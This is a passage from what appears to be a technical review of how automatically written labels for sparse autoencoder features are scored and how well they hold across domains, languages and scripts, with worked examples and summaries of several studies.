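The finance and climate texts should lower the purity of "sports records", but the rating scale can prevent this. The evaluator rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, and FADE discards every text rated 1. A finance text about a record could reasonably get a 1 for "sports records". Suppose 100 activating texts have the same mix of domains as before, and the evaluator gives all 60 sports texts a 2. If the other 40 get a 0, precision among the activating texts is 0.60. If all 40 get a 1, FADE discards them and precision rises to 1.00.

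This choice also affects later work. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses FADE for all its evaluations, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also discards partial matches. Keeping the partial matches and reporting their subjects would show whether a label's borderline cases cluster in one domain. Puri and colleagues also warn that the evaluator may have biases of its own, such as treating English as the default and naming a feature's language only when it isn't English.

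Their results confirm that simulation misses some failures. They took labels for Llama 3.1 8B from an explainer that other researchers had fine-tuned on high-scoring labels, and selected the top 10% by simulation score. Compared with all the sampled features, this group scored only slightly higher on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity. Selecting by simulation score therefore did not produce a set of labels that covered the strong activations well. For an SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 on clarity, 0.67 on responsiveness and 0.60 on purity. Texts written from these labels often failed to activate the feature, even when the labels were close to the right concept.

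### Checking the feature without a label

When a new text fails to activate a feature, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. To isolate the second possibility, Tian and colleagues have a model imitate a feature's examples from the examples alone, and they call the share of imitations that activate the feature its *sensitivity*. In early trials, also giving the model an automatic label made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

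Sensitivity estimates the precision that a perfect label would have. If only 60% of texts indistinguishable from the examples activate the feature, better wording can't raise precision much above 0.60. Ordinary label scores are a poor guide to sensitivity. Across 2,061 features, its correlation with an automatic interpretability score was only 0.24. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million.

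These averages probably describe the easier features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, or that often became inactive when they shortened its examples to about 21 tokens. In the SAEs with a million features, these two rules removed 79% of features. They would often remove a rare feature for one technical field, or a feature that depends on a long passage.

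Researchers could measure sensitivity in each domain by testing examples from one domain at a time. If the record feature had a sensitivity of 0.9 in both sport and climate, the label would clearly be the cause of the low recall in climate. A sensitivity of 0.9 in sport and 0.3 in climate would mean that the feature itself is unreliable on climate records.

### Good scores from random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on anything the subject model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

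In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random versions overlapped. They were further apart in small models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores for this control were near chance, so the scorer was not simply accepting any label.

A random network can still give the same word similar activations each time, and an SAE can turn that regularity into a feature. To measure how far features depended on single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

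$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is token $v$'s share of the feature's total activation over its strongest examples. Entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token. It tended to be lower in the random models than in the trained ones, and only in the trained models did it rise in later layers, where more abstract features are likely.

The result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a dictionary captures what a model has learned. It does not show that the labels were wrong, since "the word 'Tuesday'" can be an accurate label for a feature in a random network. Nor does it show that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models, a conclusion that Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. The average may also understate domain bias if it includes many single-word features, since these are easy to label and more abstract features are probably more prone to this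 bias. No one seems to have checked this by separating the two groups.

A label can also score well because of how the test presents its texts. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Non-activating snippets had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for activating ones. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in each non-activating snippet, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the label, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels.

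Nothing suggests that those models relied on the count, and Chen does not find that the flaw changed the ranking of features. Cutting texts at random positions removed the clue to where the activation lay. Simulation scores then averaged 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with another feature's label, so the label clearly matters in a well-built test. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without the score of a rule that ignores the label, and Chen recommends reporting both. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also found that pipeline settings affect scores more than the type of SAE does, and that fuzzing is the least stable score.

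A similar baseline would help detect domain bias. In the record example, researchers could score the one-word label "sport" alongside "sports records". If every activating text in the test is about sport, and so are 5% of the random texts, a scorer that applies "sport" perfectly has a balanced accuracy of 0.975. That is higher than the 0.965 for "sports records", so mentioning records doesn't improve the label's score.

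### Labels that fit many features

A label can predict a feature's activations well and still fail to identify the feature. Jordan McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* calls this *descriptive collision*. It analyses 722 human-annotated features from Gemma 2 2B and the smallest Pythia model. These features have only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features.

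McCann also measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722\approx9.5$ bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits of uncertainty, about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely features.

These figures describe labels written by people. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more often but tests none. This measure counts only identical wording, and automatic labels are often much longer than the sample's three-word average, so they could collide less often by this measure. The sample also has unusually many features for singular and plural words, so the 82.1% should not be applied to a whole dictionary.

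Detection cannot reveal a collision, because it scores each feature separately. If two features are active on the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which compares a feature $f$ with the $k$ features whose activating texts overlap most with its own:

$$S_{disc}=\frac1k\sum_{g\in D(f)}\Pr\left[J(t^+,L)>J(t^-,L)\right]$$

For each feature $g$ in $D(f)$, the set of features similar to $f$, the test draws a text $t^+$ that activates only $f$ and a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$. $J$ is the scorer's estimate of the probability that a text activates the feature with label $L$. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score.

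Discrimination scoring would discourage vague labels, but it could favour biased ones. Suppose the closest feature to the record feature responds to stock-market highs and is active on all the finance records. The texts that activate only the record feature are then 80% sport and 20% climate. If a scorer given the label "sports records" gets every sports pair right and guesses on the climate pairs, the label scores 0.90 against the stock-market feature.

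McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share its exact wording. The label "plural nouns" is shared by 101 features, so its score is divided by 101. Changing one of those labels to "plural nouns in algebra" would avoid most of the penalty, even if the feature is active on plural nouns everywhere.

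## How labels hold up across genres, technical fields, languages and scripts

The usual scores pool texts from every domain, so they cannot show which domains a label fails in. Measuring that requires sorting the texts by domain and scoring the label separately on each group.

### Designing a fair test

To test the label of the record feature, a researcher might choose five domains (sport, finance, climate, medicine and law) and decide which sources count as each before looking at the activations. This order matters because any collection of misses contains accidental groupings. Someone who notices that 12 of 40 missed texts mention hospitals may call medicine a weak domain, even if the label misses hospital texts no more often than others. The test texts should also be new to the explainer, with reprints excluded.

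Each domain then needs two samples: texts that activate the feature, to measure recall, and texts that fit the label, to measure precision. A balanced set of active and inactive texts cannot give precision directly, because precision depends on how common the feature is. If the feature is active on a share $\pi$ of the domain's texts, and a scorer accepts a share $R$ of the active texts and $q$ of the others, then

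$$P_D=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)q}$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.80 and $q$ is 0.05 in both sport and finance. If the feature is active on 20% of sports texts and 2% of finance texts, precision is 0.80 in sport and 0.25 in finance, although the label separates active from inactive texts equally well in both. A fair comparison should therefore include $q$ as well.

The gap between the best and worst domain summarises the result. For recall it is

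$$G=\max_D R_D-\min_D R_D$$

Chance alone produces a gap in measured recall between domains. If recall is really 0.80 in all five domains and the researcher tests 50 activating texts in each, the best and worst results will differ by about 0.13 on average. With 400 texts in each, the average difference falls to 0.05.

Domains also differ in how they express an idea, so low recall on climate text could come from the phrasing. The best control is to change the form while keeping the meaning constant, for example by writing up the same record as a news item, a company filing and a text message. Translation offers a similar control for languages. Existing studies meet only some of these conditions.

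### Labels from chatbot conversations

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies labels to kinds of text that the explainer never received. The toolkit runs documents through a "reader" model and uses the active SAE features as tags. The main SAE has 65,536 features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire trained it on chatbot conversations and wrote its feature labels from the same source.

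In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues tested how well those labels transfer. They used 1,000 documents from each of three collections: the Pile, abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each collection, they sampled 100 features active in more than 10% of the documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each document had the property that the label described, and F1 measured how well these judgements matched the activations. They repeated the test on a second SAE, for Llama 3.1 8B, with the same design, size and training data as the first.

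With Goodfire's labels unchanged, the 70B features had a similar spread of F1 scores on all three collections. The 8B features were about as stable but varied more. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the features are "fairly robust to different domains".

They then wrote new labels for each collection, using ten documents from it that activated the feature and ten others. The two models again scored about the same on the Pile and the biology abstracts, but the 70B model had a clearly higher median on GPT-5's answers, which resemble the SAE's training data. Labels poorly matched to the collection cannot explain this advantage, because each collection had its own labels. The larger model's features may fit chat text better.

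The evidence for robustness is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The paper plots the F1 scores without listing their values, and it compares whole distributions, which can hide large changes in individual features. If one feature falls from 0.9 to 0.3 between collections and another rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the distribution stays the same. The scores could also be equally mediocre in every collection. Jiang and colleagues remark that raising F1 will require more fundamental changes to SAEs, which suggests the scores had plenty of room to improve. A direct measure of domain bias would compare each feature's chat label with its new label on the same documents.

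The sampling rule also removes some of the features most likely to reveal a problem. A feature that is common in chat but almost silent in biology abstracts does not enter the biology test, and neither does a rare feature for one technical topic. Because each collection had its own sample, a difference between collections could come from the features or the labels. F1 also depends on frequency. A label that fits every document scores

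$$F1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

for a feature active in a share $p$ of them, which is 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%. Equal scores in two collections therefore do not prove that the labels are equally good.

The judge's instructions may also have helped. When the toolkit checks hypotheses about datasets, it prompts the judge to ignore anything about an "assistant" or "user". If the robustness test used the same wording, it removed the most obvious traces of chat from the labels before scoring them.

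The toolkit's search experiments suggest that the choice of texts used for labelling does matter. To find documents with a given property, the toolkit selects features whose labels resemble the query, then ranks documents by those features' activations. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 texts from each of six collections. When they relabelled every feature using the Pile and chatbot conversations, searches improved on collections similar to those two. They concluded that search works best on texts like the ones used for labelling. This test reflects how people use labels better than the F1 test does, because it selects features by their labels and can include rare ones.

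Chat wording does not always cause problems, though. In the Pile, an SAE search led by a feature labelled "Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue" found question-and-answer documents with an average precision of 0.95, against 0.51 for a search based on text embeddings. For questions about programming, an SAE search led by a feature labelled "The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations" scored only 0.20, against 0.76 for the embeddings. These are among the toolkit's best and worst results, and each SAE search combined several features, so they cannot show how often chat labels fail.

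One feature was originally labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". In a study of role-play, Jiang and colleagues relabelled it as responses that personify inanimate settings and objects. Both labels fit a howling storm, but only the new one fits a sulking lamp. The original label may therefore have described the usual subject of the examples instead of the figure of speech. Confirming this would require scoring both labels on the same texts, including plain descriptions of storms.

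### Film genres and writing styles

The toolkit also comes close to a test by genre. Jiang and colleagues took film descriptions with known genres and found the features that were more common in each genre than in the others. GPT-5 then compared the labels of each genre's top five features with the genre's name, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. The average was 0.75. One feature for action films was labelled "Action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations", an exact match, while the label of one for musicals was about developing a creative scenario.

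Labels written from chats can therefore identify film genres, at least for the features that differ most between genres. The result does not show whether any label's recall stays the same across genres. It also depends on the SAE, as average performance was notably worse with two smaller SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and their labels from Neuronpedia.

A similar experiment asked one model to answer 500 prompts in different styles, including one that presented every answer as a list of frequently asked questions. One of the features that became more common in that style was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". "Q/A transition points" describes the format well. "Educational content" may reflect the texts used for labelling, since the prompts covered general topics, although a judge might call any factual answer educational. Testing the feature on a list of questions about parking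 permits or a film festival would show whether "educational" belongs in the label.

None of these experiments gives recall and precision for the same automatic labels across news, fiction, legal writing and other genres.

### Law, peer review and finance

Law is a convenient field for testing features because lawyers have already defined the concepts that matter in some kinds of dispute. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) use a catalogue of 26 *factors*, recurring patterns of fact that favour one side in a trade-secret case. One factor is that the plaintiff took no measures to protect the information. They looked for features matching each factor in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

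A language model wrote 6,992 short passages that express a factor and 901 that express none. The passages vary in industry, type of information and narrative style. In one, a biotech company keeps its specifications on a shared drive without access controls. In another, written as an excerpt from a complaint, a company does nothing to limit which employees can view its pricing process. Two other models checked the passages' labels, and people agreed with them on 217 of 220 passages.

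Zhang and Ashley used half the passages to select the feature that best separated each factor from the rest, then tested it on the other half. At the best of three layers, single features had AUCs from 0.86 to 1.00. At the middle layer, the average AUC was about 0.95 in each model, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random features. The features therefore carry information about the factors across many invented businesses.

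Zhang and Ashley found the features by comparing activations and never used their automatic descriptions, so their study tests the features but not the labels. It also leaves open whether the features represent the legal concept or its typical wording. A classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was almost perfect, so the passages for each factor must share a distinctive vocabulary.

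A high AUC can also hide confusion between related concepts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best matched two factors: that someone could reverse-engineer the information, and that the defendant actually did. Each factor has about 135 test passages among nearly 4,000. If a feature perfectly separated passages about actual reverse engineering from all others except those about possible reverse engineering, and did no better than chance between those two groups, its AUC would still be about 0.98. The Qwen3-1.7B feature's AUC for actual reverse engineering was 0.951, so "reverse engineering" might describe it better than either factor.

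The published list of features would make the labels fairly easy to test. A researcher could give a scorer each feature's existing label, ask which passages should activate the feature, and report the results by industry and narrative style. Real court opinions, which Zhang and Ashley leave to future work, would be harder because they are much longer and contain several factors at once, often with disputed facts.

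When a label is written and tested only on peer reviews, it can mention reviews even though the test cannot show whether the feature is limited to them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses labelled features to build classifiers that recognise machine-written text, and one version works only on reviews of conference papers. The explainer receives 10 documents for each feature and a model scores the label on 50, all from the training corpus. One of the resulting labels describes the word "see" when "used as a directive or reference to look elsewhere in academic reviews". It scored 0.867 out of a maximum of 1.

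Every document in that corpus is an academic review, so deleting the label's last three words would probably leave the score unchanged. The feature might be active only in reviews, or it might also respond to "see page 12" in a washing-machine manual. The label "the word 'thorough'" doesn't mention a domain, but the corpus provides no evidence that it is accurate outside peer review.

A narrow corpus can also make a label too broad. In the paper's example, a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the corpus, the label may be just "Tom" and still score perfectly. In an informal check, the researchers turned a sample of labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the activations. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest matched too many texts to varying degrees.

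The classifiers transferred well to new collections. One version, trained on text by 41 language models and restricted to features whose labels scored at least 0.7, had an F1 of 0.91 on held-out text from the same collection and 0.92 to 0.94 on three other test sets. The features therefore remained useful for detecting machine-written text. However, the label scores came from the training corpus, so they do not show whether the labels were still accurate on the other test sets.

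In a more direct test of the labels, researchers had Gemini rewrite documents to remove whatever a feature's label described, then compared the effect on the classifier with the feature's measured importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for the mixed collection. The two collections also had different classifiers and features, so the gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone, though labels may be easier to apply when all the texts are of one kind.

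Tatsat and Shater's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) proposes using features for credit scoring, fraud detection, trading and regulatory compliance, and presents automatic labels like Neuronpedia's as a way to make those features readable. These uses depend on the labels being accurate in financial text. A label such as "credit risk" may be based on news articles, so a bank that wants to monitor that feature would need to test it separately on loan applications, analysts' notes and customer emails.

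None of these studies reports label scores for medical records or program code. The Pile contains code, but the toolkit's results are averaged over the whole collection, so a low score on code could go unnoticed.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

The most controlled evidence concerns languages and scripts. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts Cyrillic text to Latin without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning.

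The study uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. About 100 each come from news, educational texts for children and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each of these versions has a paraphrase and an unrelated text of similar length in the same language and script, making 3,600 texts in total. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest.

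Karne ran these texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which of 16,384 SAE features were active at the last token. The first part of the study compares whole sets of features. If $F(s)$ is the set active on text $s$, the overlap between two texts is

$$J(s,s')=\frac{|F(s)\cap F(s')|}{|F(s)\cup F(s')|}$$

Changing only the script gave an average feature overlap of 0.73 across all layers. Paraphrasing an English sentence gave 0.63, and replacing Serbian with Russian in the same script gave 0.50. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same in translation.

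The second part turns to individual features with labels on Neuronpedia. Karne kept a feature for a given sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. A language model then read the labels and removed those about spelling, formatting or a particular language. The remaining labels name topics, such as "diseases and conditions" or "political leaders". For each version $c$ of the sentences, the *miss rate* is

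$$MR(c)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,s)\in\mathcal P}\mathbf 1[i\notin F(s_c)]$$

where $\mathcal P$ contains the selected pairs of feature $i$ and sentence $s$, and $s_c$ is the sentence in that version. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which the feature is inactive.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses relative to Latin (95% interval) |
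|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 (0.91 to 1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 (1.23 to 1.48) |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian one. The gap with English is wide partly because the features are so reliable in English at that layer. Serbian paraphrases gave similar results to the originals, so the result is not due to particular translations.

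Most features still responded to the Serbian sentences. At layer 53, they were active on 65% of the Cyrillic versions, compared with 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. The study therefore found that the features are less reliable in Serbian, but it found few signs that they stop working altogether.

### Depth, model size and topic

The gap between English and Serbian grows with depth, but some of that growth could come from differences in how often the features selected at each layer are active. At layer 16, they were active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, compared with 5.5% at layer 53. A feature active on many sentences will match more translations by chance. Dividing each miss rate by the corresponding miss rate for unrelated sentences roughly corrects for this. The English rate then falls from 19% at layer 16 to 8% at layer 53, while the Serbian Cyrillic rate rises from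 27% to 36%. The gap still grows, so how often the features are active does not explain it.

Karne suggests that deeper layers become more specialised for the language forms that are most common in the model's training data. In recent versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, 40% to 45% of pages are in English, 6% to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. A 2016 estimate put Serbian web use at about 70% Latin script and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order, but three languages are too few to establish the cause, and Common Crawl is only a rough guide to Gemma's training data.

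Tokenisation, the way the model divides text into tokens, is another possible cause. The average sentence takes 26 tokens in English, 40 in Serbian Latin and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne found that the difference in token count between the two Serbian versions explained only 3% of the variation in their feature overlap. That analysis averaged over all layers and did not use the miss rates, so tokenisation could still contribute to the gap at layer 53.

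The pattern also appears in two smaller Gemma models. The table uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's labels for all three sizes and gives the earliest and latest layers tested.

| Model | Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian average | Cyrillic relative to Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 9.0% | 8.5% | 13.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 5.9% | 14.1% | 53.8% | 1.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 23.2% | 1.05 |
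| Gemma 3 12B | 41 | 10.0% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 1.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 13.6% | 15.0% | 19.5% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 7.9% | 12.9% | 26.3% | 1.36 |

In the late layers, Serbian misses become less common as the models get larger, while the English rate barely changes. That fits the idea that small models learn less about rare languages. The label results come from a single family of models, because Karne tested Llama 3.1 8B only for the overlap between sets of features, where the general pattern was the same.

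The study also breaks down the 27B results by topic. Averaged over the four layers, Serbian Latin miss rates ranged from 19.8% for history and geography to 26.8% for culture and entertainment. Cyrillic rates were higher in every topic, ranging from 23.8% for science and technology to 30.8% for culture and entertainment. The gap between the best and worst topic was 7 percentage points in each script, compared with a gap of 16 points between English and Serbian Cyrillic.

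These topic figures do not measure whether labels hold across topics. Karne selected each feature because it was active on the sentence in English and Russian, then checked other versions of the same sentence. A feature labelled "political leaders" could do well on this test even if it were active only in news articles and never on a politician in a travel guide.

### Whether the labels or the features fail

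Karne presents the results as a failure of labels to generalise, but a label's wording has no direct effect on the miss rate. The label only determines whether a feature enters the pool. The calculation then uses only activations, so changing "mice" to "furniture" in the label would not change the feature's miss rate.

The choice of labeller hardly mattered, even though the two labellers produced somewhat different pools from the same activations. At layer 53, the Cyrillic miss rate was 1.35 times the Latin rate with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.36 times with labels from Gemini. Karne takes this agreement as a sign that the failure lies in the features. Dropping the filter on labels also left the ratios almost unchanged. It lowered the Serbian Latin miss rate from 20.8% to 14.4% at layer 16, but only from 25.6% to 24.3% at layer 53.

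The selection method probably exaggerates the gap between languages. Every feature in the pool was active on the English original, which made it more likely to be active on the English paraphrase too. Russian had a similar advantage because its paraphrase was used for selection, but no Serbian text was. Karne therefore describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. Adding German or French without using it for selection would show how much of the gap comes from Serbian being rare and how much from leaving it out of selection. The comparison between scripts avoids this problem because neither Serbian version was used for selection.

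Checking only the last token could also overstate the number of misses. For example, one quotation about formerly diabetic mice ends with "he added". A feature labelled "mice" was active at the end of the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions but not the Serbian Cyrillic one, where it might still have been active on the word for mice. Labels usually describe the tokens on which a feature is active, which may not include the last one. Karne chose the last token because it separated related from unrelated texts most clearly when comparing feature sets. A fairer test of labels would count a miss only when the feature is inactive throughout the sentence.

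The best evidence about the labels themselves is Karne's manual check of 60 misses. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples. But the concept was clearly present in the missed sentence in only 25 cases, partly present in 10 and absent in 25.

Those 25 cases are a different kind of error. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. If the sentence has nothing to do with emergency preparedness, the label is right for the Serbian version and wrong for the English and Russian ones, where the feature responds to something the label leaves out. Rewording the label could fix this.

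The hand check covered only misses, so it cannot be used to correct the published miss rates. Suppose a pool has 100 pairs and 30 misses, and the concept is present in 17 of the missed sentences. The feature then misses 19% of the sentences that fit its label if the concept is present in 90 of all 100 sentences, but 28% if it is present in only 60. Checking a second sample, drawn from the sentences on which the features were active, would make it possible to estimate that total. A second annotator would also make the check more reliable, since Karne made every judgement alone and knew which script the feature had missed.

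When a feature misses a concept that is present in the text, as with the diabetic mice, the fault is mainly in the feature. Changing the label to "mice, except in Serbian Cyrillic" would usually make it less accurate, because even at layer 53 the selected features are active on about two thirds of the Cyrillic sentences. No simple description can predict which third they will miss. The label could still include a warning that the feature is less reliable in Serbian, which would help an auditor decide whether to rely on it.

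The study may also leave out the worst cases. A feature labelled "deception" that activates only on English text would be excluded, because it would not activate on the Russian paraphrase. To find such features, researchers would have to select them using English alone and then test them in every other language.

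## Giving the explainer broader evidence

An explainer shown only sports reports has no evidence that the feature is also active on financial text. The obvious remedy is to choose different snippets, and most attempts so far have done this by varying how strongly the feature is active on them.

### Sampling across activation levels

To sample across activation levels, a pipeline ranks the texts that activate a feature, divides the ranking into bands with equal numbers of texts, and draws the same number from each band. Paulo and colleagues use ten bands. Because the bands are the same size, the sample has, on average, the same mix of domains as all the activating texts. In the earlier example, sport made up 20% of the texts that activated the record feature but nearly all of those with the highest activations, so forty snippets sampled from all levels would include about eight from sport.

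Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing snippets for the explainer, using more than 500 features from a Gemma 2 9B SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the labels. Each test used 100 activating snippets, ten from each band, and 100 non-activating snippets. The table gives median scores.

| Snippets given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
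| Random activating snippets | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Strongest snippets only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (labels assigned at random) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from the strongest snippets were shorter and more specific, so they rejected inactive texts better but missed more of the weak activations. Overall, the choice of snippets made only a small difference. Scores varied far more between features, with detection scores for the middle half ranging from 0.64 to 0.85 under banded sampling. The test also used banded sampling to choose its activating snippets, which probably raised the scores of the banded labels.

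Labels written from the strongest snippets did get the best embedding scores, which are higher when a label resembles the activating texts in subject. That would make sense if these labels name subjects more often, but Paulo and colleagues did not check whether they do.

Two features show how broader sampling can improve or worsen a label. From the snippets that activated the first feature most strongly, the explainer described it as the concept of a buffer, in physical barriers, chemistry or computing. Snippets from all activation levels also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and the label that included them raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The narrower label already covered several domains, so the improvement came from adding words rather than domains. The second feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the label from its strongest snippets scored 0.89 on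 detection. When weaker snippets were included, the explainer missed the subject of food and described prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity instead, and the score fell to 0.54.

None of these scores separates the results by domain, so the benefit for domain bias is an inference. Other ways of broadening the evidence had little effect on the scores. Increasing the number of snippets from 10 to 40 raised median detection from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 did no better. Switching from RedPajama to the Pile raised it from 0.74 to 0.76, but both are broad collections, so this is little evidence of what switching from a narrow collection to a broad one would do.

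Later pipelines differ in whether they sample beyond the highest activations. Kim and colleagues sample from four activation bands, and O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use ten to label features of medical text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range. However, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still uses the ten highest-activating sentences. Puri and colleagues sample from the 1,000 texts with the highest activations, about 0.001% of their dataset. This avoids a few extreme outliers but stays very close to the top, and they leave more complex sampling to future work.

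*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) keeps only each feature's ten strongest examples because weaker ones add noise, as seems to have happened with the food feature.

### Inactive texts, duplicates and variety

Explainers usually receive only texts on which the feature is active. Adding inactive texts could correct some of their labels. If the record feature is inactive on "a record of 12 wins and 3 losses", the word "record" is not enough to activate it. If it is inactive on a report of a player's transfer, sport is not enough either. But only an active example from another domain can show that sport is unnecessary.

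Poorly chosen inactive texts could even strengthen the bias. If the active texts are all about sport and the inactive ones are random web pages, the label "sport" separates the two groups almost perfectly. The inactive texts should therefore come from the same domains as the active ones.

Paulo and colleagues and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* use inactive texts to score labels but not to write them, so their results do not show whether an explainer would write better labels if it saw such texts. Jiang and colleagues gave their explainer ten inactive documents when they relabelled features for new collections. However, they changed both the collection and the prompt, so comparing the new labels with the old ones does not show how much the inactive documents contributed.

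Removing near-duplicates leaves more room for other evidence. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, keep only the strongest span from each document, but spans from different documents can still repeat each other. For one feature, all five spans consist of a marker for the start of an instruction followed by "Provide step". Wu and colleagues also applied the rule to both methods they compared with their own, so the experiment does not measure its effect. Removing duplicates would not do much for the record feature, because the replacement text will probably be about sport too.

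There is better evidence on how a lack of variety harms labels. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts whose activations align as closely as possible with a given direction in the subject model. They used it on 512 SAE features of Qwen3.6-27B, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each feature from 16 of the generated texts or from 16 passages of ordinary web text. The scorer recognised 38% of new activating passages with labels from the generated texts, compared with 71% with labels from web text. The labels from generated texts were narrower and better at ruling out inactive passages, the same trade-off that Paulo and colleagues found.

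The generated texts were less varied than passages from the corpus. A set of eight generated texts contained an estimated 2.2 distinct texts on average, compared with 2.9 for a set of eight passages. Choosing generated texts for variety instead of strength did not close the gap in label quality, possibly because the generator had learned to produce the single best match, which left little variety to choose from. The test passages were also web text, which may have favoured labels written from web text.

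### Drawing evenly from domains and languages

Sampling across activation levels preserves whatever imbalance the corpus has. If 95% of the texts that activate a feature are about sport, an average of 38 out of 40 sampled snippets will be about sport too. *Domain-balanced sampling* instead takes the same number of active examples from each domain. Karne proposes a multilingual version, in which pipelines would draw top-activating examples from several languages, but leaves testing it to future work.

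The record feature shows how this might work and what the drawbacks might be. Suppose it is active on 100 texts and its weaker activations are less reliable. The last column gives the share of texts in each row that clearly compare something with an earlier record.

| Activation | Sport | Finance | Climate | Clear comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 38 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Moderate | 15 | 14 | 6 | 80% |
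| Weak | 7 | 9 | 9 | 40% |

The explainer receives 12 snippets. Suppose the 12 strongest are all from sport, and that the share of clear comparisons at each level is the same in every domain. Four ways of choosing the snippets then give these averages:

| Selection | Sport | Finance | Climate | Clear comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 strongest | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 12 at random | 7.2 | 3 | 1.8 | 9.4 |
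| 4 at random from each domain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8.4 |
| The 4 strongest from each domain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10.8 |

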